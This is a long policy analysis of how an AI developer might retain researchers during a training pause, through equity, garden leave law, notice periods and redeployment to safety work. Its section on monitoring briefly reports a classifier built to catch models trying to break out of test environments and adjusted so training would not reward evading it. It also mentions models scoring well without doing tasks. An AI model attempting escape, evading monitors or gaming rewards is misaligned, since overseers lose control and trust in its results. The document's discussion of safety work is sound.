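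Options are vesting faster. On 30 June, the outstanding options carried a paper gain of $98.2 billion, of which about 51% had vested, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. By 30 September, the gain had grown to $119 billion and the vested part to about 61%, based on the figures in The Standard's *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The unvested gain fell slightly, from about $48 billion to $46 billion, even though the total grew. Anthropic's early staff, who know its methods best, mostly hold options, so the company has been losing this way of keeping them.

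The prospectus gives exact terms for a few executives. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options when he joined in 2024, at an exercise price of $1.30. According to a Financial Express article on executives' pay, a quarter vested after a year and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. He had about 8.2 million unvested options at the end of 2025. Around 5 million should still have been unvested at the listing, and he would gain roughly $400 million on them at the $83 offer price. No rival is likely to buy out a stake that large for a finance chief, and few would do so for a researcher.

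Someone who joined later has much less to lose. The table assumes that Anthropic used the share price on each date to set the number of shares in a $4 million grant. It values those shares at $88.30, the closing price on the second day of trading, and ignores any vesting in between. The price on the first date comes from the company's valuation of executives' stock, and the price on the second comes from a sale it arranged for shareholders, including current and former staff.

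| Date of grant | Share price | Value at $88.30 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $17.66 | $20.0 million |
| April 2026 | $25.91 | $13.6 million |
| Listing, at the offer price | $83.00 | $4.3 million |
| Listing, at the opening price | $111.50 | $3.2 million |

Two equally skilled researchers in the same job could therefore differ sixfold in what they would lose by leaving. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so at least four in five of its employees joined in that period, many when the share price was already high. If a pause hurt the share price, the newest employees would have the weakest financial reason to stay. They also know fewer of the company's older methods, which limits the damage if they leave.

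### Why a lock-up doesn't keep anyone employed

A lock-up stops people from selling their shares for a period after a listing. Employees who resign keep the shares they already own, so a lock-up does not tie them to the company, though news reports sometimes describe it as if it did.

Anthropic's lock-up releases shares in stages. Employees could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its annual results in early 2027. Its seven co-founders can't sell most of their stock for a year. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reported that the first release covered former employees as well as current ones. MarketWatch put that release at up to 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offer price.

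A researcher with $10 million of vested shares who sells $1 million on the first day and resigns in December still owns the other $9 million. She can sell $3.5 million of it after the annual results, just as she could if she had stayed, and she loses only her unvested stock. At most, a lock-up delays her resignation indirectly, because she may need cash before starting a company or taking a year off.

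After the second release, most Anthropic employees have to use trading plans, which fix the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale in advance. American rules require at least 30 days between making a plan and selling, and Anthropic has extended that to 60 for many employees, as Mint reported. Employees can make a plan only in a five-day window around each set of quarterly results. Companies usually impose trading plans only on senior managers. If the requirement doesn't apply to former employees, it gives current ones a small reason to leave.

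The trading plans could nonetheless help during a pause. Staff will often know before investors do whether new safeguards are passing their tests, and that knowledge could move the share price. When employees have fixed their share sales in advance, managers can discuss the results more openly, with less worry about insider trading. Managers at a listed developer without these plans may feel they have to tell researchers very little about when work will restart.

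### Why vested wealth weakens later offers

The research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former Anthropic employees would hold at least $1 million of vested equity after the listing. The Standard reported that Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that 598 people other than the founders would hold at least $100 million in equity. Both firms used models based on public information, and Reuters could not verify the results. Even if the figures are much too high, many people a developer would want to keep no longer need to work.

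The same bonus matters less to someone who is already wealthy. A simple assumption in economics is that people judge a gain as a fraction of the wealth they already have. On that assumption, if a $1 million bonus is enough to keep a researcher with $2 million, a developer would have to offer $25 million to give one with $50 million an equally strong reason to stay.

A rich researcher would give up far more pay for work she enjoys than a less wealthy one would. If a pause makes her work dull, more money is needed to compensate her, while the dollar value of her unvested stock stays the same. This makes her harder to keep with stock during a long pause, and a better assignment may do more than any grant.

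A rival's buy-out also means less to a researcher who is already wealthy from vested stock, which may partly explain why some researchers turned down Meta's offers in 2025. Money matters less to these researchers whoever offers it, so they may leave for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as a wish to start a company, give money away or rest.

### OpenAI's exit terms of 2024

For some years OpenAI used vested equity as leverage over departing employees, though not to make them stay. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that employees who left had to sign a release that included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. According to the paperwork, they had to sign within 60 days to keep their vested equity. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed.

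Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on governance, refused to sign. He believed this would cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI's documents also gave it broad power to shut former staff out of share sales, which were then almost the only way to turn the equity into money.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about it. Vox then published incorporation papers with his signature that gave the company this kind of power. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. CNBC reported the next month that former staff could also sell as much as current staff in future share sales. Previously,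 former staff had been limited to $2 million and current staff to $10 million.

OpenAI withdrew the terms because they had badly damaged its reputation, both with the public and with its own staff. The story broke in the same week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two leaders of its long-term safety work, resigned, and employees were already asking whether management meant what it said. The threat also made the stock a weaker reason to stay. A researcher who thinks the company might cancel her shares after they vest will value the next grant less, and she may prefer to leave while she is still on good terms with management.

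The episode suggests that a developer about to pause should avoid ad hoc changes to equity that people have already earned. Threatening to take it away could frighten a few people into staying, but would probably persuade many more that they should own less of the company's stock.

### Nvidia's special grants

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, recently dealt with a fall in its share price that was unrelated to any pause. By December 2026 its shares were more than 30% below their October peak, after a scandal involving its chief executive. Hindustan Times, citing a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reported that the company had begun giving some employees one-time RSUs that vest in two years instead of the usual four. Nvidia also moved a separate round of grants forward from March 2027 to December. The company declined to comment.

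The fall is about as large as in the earlier example, where the researcher's unvested stock lost $900,000. If her employer replaced the lost value with a grant vesting monthly over two years, she would receive an extra $37,500 a month at current prices, twice as much as with a four-year grant. But after a year only $450,000 of it would remain unvested, compared with $675,000 of the four-year grant. A short grant gives her more reason to stay now but less later, so it suits an employer that expects its trouble to pass.

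It is too early to know whether Nvidia's grants have kept anyone. They do show that a very profitable company facing a steep fall in its share price thought some employees' existing unvested stock was not enough to keep them.

### What a pausing developer can do with its stock

The most direct response to a fall in the share price is a new grant. Restoring $900,000 to each of 200 researchers takes $180 million of stock at the lower price. If the price later recovers, the developer will have overpaid. A researcher whose unvested stock was topped up from $2.1 million to $3 million would then have almost $4.3 million, instead of the $3 million she would have had without the fall. Existing shareholders bear that cost, though they may not mind much if their shares have recovered too.

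A listed company also has to time its grants carefully. If it grants stock just before announcing that training will restart, the share price may jump and investors may accuse it of giving insiders a discount. In 2021 the US securities regulator told companies to consider such news when they value these awards. Granting stock on a fixed schedule avoids most of the suspicion.

Speeding up vesting is usually a mistake, even though staff like it and it costs little cash, because it removes the reason to stay. In the study by Jochem and colleagues, companies lost chief executives at three times the earlier rate after doing it. It is much safer for the developer to promise that stock will vest at once for anyone it lays off because it abandons the halted project. That protects people from what they fear most in a pause without rewarding anyone for resigning.

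A developer can't simply slow the vesting of stock it has already granted, because employees hold it under contracts. Suspending vesting until work restarts would be worse, since it would cut everyone's pay because of a decision management made. Many stock plans do suspend vesting during long unpaid leave, so a developer that offers researchers time off should say in writing whether their vesting continues. New grants can vest more slowly from the start. If a $4 million grant vests at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% over its four years, the researcher has $2.2 million unvested after 30 months, compared with $1.5 million under even vesting. But she would have earned $700,000 less by then, and a rival that offers even vesting will point this out.

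A price guarantee deals more precisely with the risk that a pause creates. The developer promises that if the shares are below their pre-pause price when they vest, it will pay the difference in cash to anyone still employed. If the price fell 30% and never recovered, the researcher in the example would still receive the full $3 million in stock and cash, and the developer would pay $900,000 of it in cash. The developer would owe nothing on shares that vested after the price recovered, so it would avoid the overpayment that comes with a new grant.

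The guarantee is still expensive to offer. It works like a put option, a right to sell at a fixed price. By the standard formula, such a right is worth roughly a quarter of the stock it covers, or about $750,000 for this researcher, if the share price varies by 60% a year, which is high but believable for a newly listed AI company. The company would also have to pay when it was doing badly. A developer can limit the cost by covering only a fall of more than 15%, say, or only the stock that vests within a year of the announcement. The guarantee also helps safety, because staff who know that a pause won't reduce their pay have less reason to oppose one.

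The last option is a planned share sale, which mainly helps at a company that isn't publicly traded. Anthropic's 2025 buyback is an example of how to limit one. Staff needed at least two years' service and could sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Former employees could take part on the same terms, so nobody had to stay at the company in order to sell.

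A developer could instead open a share sale only to people still employed on a date several months into the pause. This would give them a reason to stay until then, but it would favour current staff over former staff, a practice much like one OpenAI gave up after an outcry in 2024. The incentive would also end with the sale, after which staff would have more cash and less need of a job. A small sale that lets people pay taxes or buy a house is therefore better than a large one that makes them financially independent. The developer should settle the date and price before it announces the pause, so that staff don't suspect it of buying their shares cheaply while they are worried.

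## Garden leave, long notice and fixed-term contracts

A bonus or a stock grant keeps a researcher only if it outweighs a rival's offer. Garden leave lets her leave but delays her from joining the rival until some of what she knows is out of date. Employers can enforce it in the United Kingdom and Florida, but in California they mostly have to pay the departing researcher to agree to wait.

### How garden leave works

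Garden leave usually depends on a long notice period. Suppose a researcher's contract requires six months' notice and allows the company to send her home for all of it. She resigns on 1 March. The company closes her accounts the same day, collects her laptop and stops telling her about its work. It pays her salary until 31 August, and her stock normally keeps vesting because she is still an employee. She can't start at a rival until 1 September.

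A noncompete begins only when the employment ends, and British workers usually get no pay while it lasts, according to The Irish Times' *The career costs of non-competes* (2026). Some employers impose a noncompete after a long notice period. Damien Couture, a trader in London, had served 12 months' notice at Jump Trading when the company sued him to enforce a noncompete of up to another year. They settled and he kept his new job, after he had spent almost £1 million on lawyers.

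An employee on voluntary paid leave, such as the time off for unhappy employees suggested in the LessWrong post, hasn't resigned and expects to come back. The leave may stop a bored researcher from looking for another job, but if she has already accepted an offer, it can't delay her departure beyond the notice her contract requires.

### Google DeepMind's leave terms

The best-known example at an AI developer is Google DeepMind in the United Kingdom. Business Insider described its terms in April 2025, and other outlets' summaries differ on how many staff they covered. Al-Sibai, in *Google Is Allegedly Paying Top AI Researchers to Just Sit Around*, wrote that some British staff were paid to do nothing for six months after quitting and that a smaller number faced up to a year. HRKatha, an Indian human resources site, said the six-month term covered most DeepMind employees, including people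 who worked on the Gemini models, and that the length depended on seniority and how critical the person's work was. "Some" is the safer reading, since HRKatha was summarising other reports.

These accounts use "noncompete" and "garden leave" almost interchangeably, so it is unclear how much of the time off fell within the notice period and how much came after employment ended. That distinction affects how a British court would treat the time off.

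Staff complained mainly about the length of the noncompetes. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* repeated one former employee's question: "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, said publicly that DeepMind staff were contacting him in despair about how to get out of their terms. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used noncompetes selectively.

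Edward Hughes had a shorter garden leave, of three months, before co-founding the London startup Inherent, The Irish Times reported. He compared waiting for a recruit to buying a star striker who then misses the start of the season.

Google changed its British contracts in autumn 2026 after some researchers objected to a clause that barred them from ever criticising the company. It removed the part that applied after employment from new hires' contracts and told staff it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google did not mention shorter garden leave in its statement. The garden leave terms did not prevent the prominent departures of June 2026, though it isn't clear that those terms covered the people who left.

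### What British courts will enforce

To enforce a noncompete in Britain, an employer must show that it is reasonable, meaning that it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than that interest requires. Eversheds Sutherland's *The UK Government Signals Reform Of Non-compete Clauses* (2026) lists confidential information, customer relationships and workforce stability among the interests that count. An AI developer would rely mainly on confidential information, and perhaps on workforce stability if a whole team was leaving. Courts are likely to uphold a noncompete of more than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025).

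Courts are somewhat more willing to enforce garden leave, because the employee is still being paid. But the employer normally needs a contract term that lets it send the employee home. In *William Hill v. Tucker* (1998), a betting company tried to hold a senior dealer to six months' notice without giving him any work. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce this because his job was specialised, he needed to practise his skills, and nothing in his contract allowed the company to keep him idle.

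Even with a suitable clause, a judge can shorten the garden leave. In *GFI v. Eaglestone* (1993), a currency options broker had agreed to 20 weeks' notice, but the court held him to 13, partly because the company had already let colleagues go to the same rival on much shorter notice. A developer that waives garden leave for the first few researchers who quit will find it harder to hold the rest to the full period.

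*William Hill* also matters during a pause, because an ordinary garden leave clause covers only people who have given notice. If a pause leaves a London researcher who has not resigned with nothing to do for months, she could argue that her employer is breaking the contract by denying her work. A serious enough breach would let her leave at once and, under *General Billposting v. Atkinson* (House of Lords, 1909), would usually release her from her noncompete too. A British developer should therefore give idle researchers real work or agree with them in advance that the contract allows periods without any.

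These rules may soon change. British governments have considered reforming noncompetes since 2016 without passing a law, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026). In 2023 one government promised a three-month limit, and some employers responded by lengthening their notice periods and using more garden leave. On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised new legislation, and the Budget later that month confirmed that it would apply to the whole economy. Ministers have not chosen between a ban, a time limit and a salary threshold, and they plan to publish details in early 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026).

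A ban that covered only people below a salary threshold would leave frontier researchers' noncompetes in place, whereas a three-month limit would shorten most of them. If Parliament restricts only noncompetes, employers will probably turn to garden leave, as Ward-Brennan predicted in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* (2026). The 22 founders and executives who wrote to the government in September 2026 foresaw this and asked it to curb long notice and garden leave as well, according to Koopman's *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth* (2026). Ministers have promised to consult on wider restrictive practices. That could lead to a cap on notice periods, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *PM Announces Plans To Restrict The Use Of Non-competes* (2026). A developer can use its current British terms in a pause that starts next month, but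 they may not be enforceable in one that starts in 2028.

### Florida's four-year limit

Florida's rule is the most favourable to employers in the United States. Its CHOICE Act, in force since July 2025, allows garden leave and noncompetes of up to four years for people who earn more than twice the average wage in the relevant county. The Irish Times reported that Citadel, a hedge fund based in Florida, lobbied for the law.

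To use the garden leave provisions, an employer must tell the employee in writing that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least seven days to consider the offer. The employer can require her to work for the first 90 days of her notice. After that she doesn't have to work, and the employer pays her base salary and benefits but doesn't have to pay bonuses.

The CHOICE Act also makes enforcement much easier for employers. In most states, an employer that wants an urgent order has to persuade the judge that it will probably win and that waiting would cause lasting harm. Under the Act, a court must grant the order when the employer asks, and the employee needs strong evidence to have it lifted.

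Florida's rule covers people who mainly work in the state, and some who work elsewhere for a company based there. It would be of little use against a researcher in San Francisco, because California refuses to enforce such terms regardless of where the parties signed them. A developer could move a sensitive team to Florida, but few researchers would accept the move and a possible four-year wait without much more money.

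### Notice and loyalty in California

Most California employees work at will, so either side can end the job at any time. The state's Labor Code does not require an employee to give notice, but the employer must provide her final pay on her last day if she gives at least 72 hours' notice, and has up to 72 hours to pay if she gives less.

A developer can put three months' notice in a contract but has little power to enforce it. California courts do not order people to work. The developer could sue for damages, but it would struggle to quantify its loss, and the stay-or-pay law will probably rule out a fixed charge for leaving early. If it asked a court to keep the researcher from joining a rival during those three months, she could argue that the notice period was in effect a noncompete, and she would have a good chance of winning because the noncompete statute is now so broad.

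But she owes her employer loyalty while she remains employed. She can interview with a rival and accept its offer, but she can't work for it until she leaves. In *Techno-Lite v. Emcod* (2020), a California appeal court upheld a promise not to compete during employment, because the state's ban on noncompetes protects people who have left. Senior people have stricter duties. In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), the California Supreme Court held the president of a legal publisher liable for secretly helping a rival recruit the company's staff before he resigned. It also held the rival liable.

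The duty of loyalty largely ends when the employee resigns, so a developer in California has to make a long notice period attractive. It could promise $300,000 to anyone who gives three months' notice and remains employed throughout, with no access to research systems during that time. To comply with the law described earlier, the payment should depend only on serving the notice, not on where the person works next. A rival that wants a researcher immediately can pay her the $300,000 she would forfeit by leaving early. The offer should work better on people who are starting a company or want a rest, since they lose less by waiting.

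### Fixed-term contracts

California law provides one way to enforce a delay, which Hollywood studios and sports teams have used. A court can't order someone to perform a personal services contract, but under section 3423 of the Civil Code it can sometimes stop them from working for anyone else during the contract's term. The contract must be in writing and guarantee a minimum level of pay, which any frontier researcher's salary would easily exceed. The services must have a "special, unique, unusual, extraordinary, or intellectual character", and money must not be enough to compensate for losing them.

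For example, the basketball player Rick Barry left the San Francisco Warriors for a team across the bay in Oakland while the Warriors still had a contractual claim to one more season. A court barred him from playing for anyone else that season, and he sat it out. A California appeal court upheld the order in *Lemat v. Barry* (1969).

On the same reasoning, a court might bar a researcher who leaves a two-year contract after eight months from working for a rival for up to 16 months. The leading cases involve athletes and entertainers, so it is unclear whether an AI researcher's work is unique in the required sense. The word "intellectual" supports the developer's case, but a company that employs hundreds of researchers would have trouble showing that it could not replace one of them, except perhaps the person who led a particular training run. It would also have to explain why the order was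 not a noncompete, since noncompetes are banned and the legislature has strengthened the ban since *Lemat*.

Under California Labor Code section 2855, an employer can't enforce a personal service contract against an employee for more than seven years from the start of her service. When the actress Olivia de Havilland turned down roles, Warner Bros. suspended her and added the time to her contract. In *De Haviland v. Warner Bros.* (1944), a California appeal court held that seven years meant seven calendar years. A developer therefore couldn't extend a contract past that limit to make up for months lost to a pause.

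A fixed term also binds the developer, which gives up the freedom to lay the researcher off unless the contract preserves it. If the developer promised her a specific job, such as leading pretraining, and then halted that work for a year, she could argue that it had broken the contract first. She would also want a lot of money to sign, since nearly everyone else in her labour market works at will. Fixed terms might suit five or ten irreplaceable people, but they would be a poor standard contract.

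### How much a delay protects

The value of garden leave depends on how fast know-how loses its value to a rival. The simplest assumption is that it halves over a fixed period, the half-life. If the half-life is h months, the share of the original value left after t months is

2^(−t/h)

If the value has a half-life of six months, about 71% remains after three months of leave and 25% after 12 months. The six-month figure is illustrative rather than measured, and the table shows how much these percentages depend on it.

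| Half-life (assumed) | Left after 3 months | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 24 months | 92% | 84% | 71% |

Each extra month protects less than the one before. With a six-month half-life, 29% of the original value is lost in the first three months, but only about 10% in the last three months of the first year. Three quarters is gone by the end of that year, and Florida's four-year maximum would leave less than 0.5%.

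Some kinds of know-how go out of date faster than others. The settings for one training run may be obsolete as soon as rivals move to a new design. Knowing that a whole approach fails can save a rival money for years. Skill in rescuing a large run hardly goes out of date, though a year away from the work may weaken it. Couture, the trader, thinks that after about a year people remember only skill and experience, which are too imprecise to count as confidential information. This is one person's opinion about finance, but it fits the British courts' reluctance to go beyond 12 months.

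Publication shortens a secret's half-life. Departures do too, because a rival gains little from a hire who brings a secret that an earlier hire already shared. Faster research by AI systems should also shorten it, because a rival can rediscover a method sooner.

An industry-wide pause would probably lengthen the half-life of a researcher's know-how considerably. If nobody is running large training jobs, rivals don't discover the same methods independently and existing methods don't become obsolete. Suppose the half-life rises to 24 months. After a year of leave, the know-how would still have 71% of its value, the same as after three months in normal times. A rival can't use it in a large run until the pause ends, so leave that expires before then protects very little. A researcher who resigns on the first day of a one-year shared pause and takes six months' leave still reaches her new employer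 in time to help plan its first run after the pause.

### What garden leave costs

A developer that puts a departing researcher on garden leave pays their full salary and stock for no work. For a researcher with a $500,000 salary and $1 million of stock vesting each year, six months of leave costs $750,000. If 40 of the 200 researchers in the earlier bonus example left, putting all of them on leave would cost $30 million, compared with $180 million for bonuses that kept 20 of them. Garden leave is cheaper because the developer pays only the people who go, but the developer keeps none of them. Sending capabilities researchers home during a pause loses less work than usual because their main project has already stopped.

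Long notice also makes recruitment harder, because candidates who have seen friends wait a year will ask about it before signing. Jacomo Corbo, the founder of the engineering software company PhysicsX, told The Irish Times that long notice and leave in Europe had led his company to look more to the United States for staff. The letter to the British government called labour mobility a collective action problem, because no company wants to drop its restrictions while competitors keep theirs. The reverse applies in San Francisco, where the first developer to demand six months' notice would lose candidates to all the others.

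The most awkward drawback of long notice is that it encourages people to resign before a pause begins. Suppose a researcher with a six-month notice period hears that her employer may pause in the summer. If she waits for the announcement to resign, she will spend the first six months of the pause at home. If she resigns in January, she can start at a rival in July. With two weeks' notice, she would have no reason to resign over a rumoured pause that might never happen.

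A developer can reduce these early resignations by letting people withdraw their notice at any time during the leave and keep their old role and unvested stock. Managers should stay in touch with them for the same reason. Someone who resigned because of a pause may well change her mind if work restarts while she is still on the payroll.

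## Moving capabilities researchers onto safety, security and evaluation work

Redeployment gives researchers other work to do during a pause, which bonuses and stock do not. It costs little because the developer is already paying their salaries, and it may allow an earlier restart if a shortage of people to build and test safeguards is causing delays. But it also changes researchers' jobs, and some who would otherwise have waited out the pause may quit if the transfer is handled carelessly.

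### Matching people to tasks

Most capabilities researchers run experiments on large models, study the results and write the code that trains the next version. Much safety work needs the same skills. One Anthropic safety team advertised for "pragmatic research scientists and engineers with strong experimental skills", and many people in pretraining fit that description.

Evaluation work is probably the easiest move for people who build RL environments. They can already write a task and a program to score it, and they know how models can score well without doing the task. But they often don't understand the danger being tested, such as how a real cyberattack unfolds, so they need to work with a specialist.

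Monitoring is also close to capabilities researchers' old work. In summer 2026 Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, to detect when a model tried to break out of its test environment and block the action before it ran. The company had to modify the classifier for reinforcement learning (RL) so that training would not reward the model for evading it. This work requires an understanding of how rewards shape behaviour, which RL researchers have. Fortune reported that OpenAI's new security controls, which include more monitoring, add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. Engineers who have spent years making training more efficient would be well suited to reducing that overhead.

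Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, suits researchers who know model architectures well, though its methods take some months to learn. Researchers' suitability for security work depends more on the task. People who wrote the software that schedules training jobs are well placed to fix its weaknesses, but tracking down an intruder is a separate profession. Anthropic also lists policy among the areas where it has to improve quickly, but few capabilities researchers have any training in it.

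The times in the table are rough guesses for a strong researcher working with a specialist.

| Task | What carries over | What is new | Time to become useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing RL environments | Nearly everything | Stricter rules for review | Days |
| Evaluations | Writing and scoring tasks | Knowledge of the threat | Weeks |
| Monitoring | Training classifiers, designing rewards | Thinking like an attacker | Weeks |
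| Securing one's own research systems | Knowledge of how they work | Access control | Weeks |
| Interpretability | Knowledge of model architectures | Methods and literature | Two to six months |
| Penetration testing and incident response | Programming | Most of the job | A year or more |
| Biological risk | Designing tests | Biology and laboratory practice | Years |
| Policy | Technical knowledge | Law and government | A year or more |

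The number of specialists available to guide newcomers limits how many people a developer can move at once. If each member of a 30-person safety team can guide two newcomers, the team can take 60. Sending it 200 would leave 140 without guidance and slow down the original 30, who may be doing the work that the restart depends on. The developer would do better to move some teams whole, under their existing managers, and give each one a self-contained problem. Those teams could also return to capabilities work intact when the pause ends.

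The developer should prepare a list of tasks, each with a named supervisor, before it announces a pause, and then let researchers choose among them. Researchers who pick their own project are less likely to treat it as a way to pass the time until the pause ends.

### Securing computing time

Halting a training run frees chips, but safety researchers may not get them. Product teams want them to serve customers, and other researchers want them for the smaller experiments that continue.

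OpenAI has shown how a vague promise of computing power can fail. In July 2023 it set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to that and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote on resigning that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement how much the team would get each month, so managers could postpone most of it without openly breaking the promise. A pausing developer should commit a stated number of chips from a stated date, and have someone who doesn't run a product or training team allocate them.

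In a very broad pause, computing time may be unavailable to everyone. OpenAI's halt in September 2026 covered internal inference as well as training, so a researcher who had just moved to evaluation could have run very few tests on the newest models. She could still have tested older models, read saved records of what the newer ones had done, or built stronger test environments. The developer's list should include some tasks like these.

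Access to model weights is another constraint. Interpretability researchers usually need it, but a developer overhauling its security is trying to give it to fewer people. Newcomers can begin on smaller models or use tools that let them query the weights but not copy them.

### Settling status and promotion

A developer promotes capabilities researchers for making models score higher. An evaluator may spend months establishing that a model can't do something dangerous, which is useful but unimpressive in a performance review. Review panels should judge how good the test was, regardless of the result. A transferred researcher will also look weak compared with people who have done the work for five years, so the developer could promise that her rating won't fall in the first year. She should also keep her title, stock grants and any retention bonus.

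The first people to move influence whether others will. If the head of pretraining takes on a safety project, others can follow without seeming to have lost an argument. But good researchers won't volunteer if managers use the transfers to get rid of their weakest staff. OpenAI has an additional problem because it fired three safety researchers in the October 2026 dispute that Chan reported.

Safety researchers also have careers to protect. They may resent newcomers who earn more and expect to lead, and those who have been asking for more staff for years may resent it most. Letting safety researchers choose who joins their teams and keeping them in charge of their projects would help.

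Developers publish much more of their safety research than of their training methods, so a researcher who has had to keep her best work secret gains the chance to publish under her own name when she moves to safety. Publishing also makes her more visible to recruiters. But if a rival hires her, what she learned in the safety job will mostly help it make its models safer, which is a much smaller loss to the world than a leaked training secret.

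### Deciding whether and when people return

Many researchers will agree to move only if they know they can go back. The developer can set a return date, let researchers return when they finish a piece of work, or leave the choice to each person.

In spring 2026, Anthropic required each reassigned team to meet strict exit criteria for its new work before returning to its earlier job, and most teams had met them by early summer. Such criteria keep people from drifting back once the urgency fades, but they also give anyone who misses her old project a reason to declare the new one finished. Anthropic separately found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about RL environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. Whatever the reviewers' reasons, someone who isn't waiting to return should decide whether a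 team has met its criteria.

Exit criteria work less well in a long pause, because a team may meet them while its old work is still on hold. With a fixed term of perhaps six or nine months, followed by a choice of assignments, the researcher at least knows how long she is committing for. The right to return should specify her old team, or an equivalent post if the developer abandons the project.

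Some researchers will want to stay in safety work after the pause. The training team will then restart short of staff, but those who moved will still be at the company and able to answer questions.

### The transfers of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both moved large numbers of staff in 2026, though mostly engineers whose own work no pause had stopped.

In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its defences. Its security team led the effort, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers, equal to about 3% of its September headcount of 5,300, to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also rotated out of pretraining or RL to work on safeguards and security, but the company hasn't said how many.

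OpenAI followed in August. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security, according to a single source in *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV. OpenAI also gave a figure of 25%, but for "product engineers", as The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* reported. Production engineers usually keep services running and product engineers build features, so the two accounts may describe somewhat different groups. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* described the engineers as setting aside some time to find and fix weaknesses, which sounds less like a full transfer, but it is unclear how much time they gave.

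OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* gives the best description of the work, and probably covers the same security sprint. OpenAI declared an internal "code red" and assigned more than 250 people from its security, applied and research departments. They covered over 100 service areas and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. AI agents wrote all the patches and gradually took over more of the sorting and testing, while people set limits, handled exceptions and checked the results. Having agents do the routine work probably makes it easier to use engineers with little security training, so the retraining times in the table may shorten. OpenAI plans another sprint but as of 3 November had not said when it would begin, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

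Anthropic's 150 engineers and OpenAI's quarter show that a developer can move many engineers within weeks when its leaders treat the work as urgent. Neither group consisted of capabilities researchers, so they offer little evidence on whether a pretraining researcher would accept the same move or stay for a year. The researchers who rotated out of Anthropic's training teams in spring are much more relevant, as are the more than 100 technical employees it is moving during its current delay. If Anthropic published how many of them later resigned, compared with colleagues who kept their roles, that would be the first direct evidence on redeployment in a pause.

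### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

A researcher who moves to safety work will want to know whether her new team will still exist in a year. OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designs ways to prevent them, is a discouraging example, although OpenAI disputes what happened to the team.

OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its new head of preparedness in 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. In July, when its head of safety systems was leaving, the company made Mia Glaese vice-president of research and safety and put its safety department under her. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, chief research officer Mark Chen said the change would give safety engineers a say much earlier in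 model development, and the company kept the post of head of preparedness.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July (relayed in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI replied the next day, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the newspaper did not withdraw its story. OpenAI said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

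Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, noted that OpenAI did not dispute that senior staff within existing teams had taken over the separate risk areas. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether specialists spread across several teams still amount to a preparedness team. Constantin was concerned that no single team now sees all the risks together. OpenAI says Jain does, but one manager with several specialists reporting to her isn't the same as a group whose whole job is to compare their findings.

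Spreading safety staff among research teams makes redeployment easier, because a capabilities researcher can work on monitoring without leaving the colleagues she likes and can easily return to her old work. But a manager with a deadline can also easily borrow her for that work. A separate team protects her time better, but she loses more if the company reorganises it. OpenAI has also moved people in the opposite direction. In July 2024, it reassigned Aleksander Mądry, then head of preparedness, to work on AI reasoning.

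### Researchers who left when their work changed

Several people left OpenAI between late 2025 and early 2026 as it moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, drew on interviews with ten current and former employees. Researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits, and those who did not work on language models often had requests refused or got too little to test their ideas. One former senior employee said that anyone outside the main projects "always felt like a second-class citizen".

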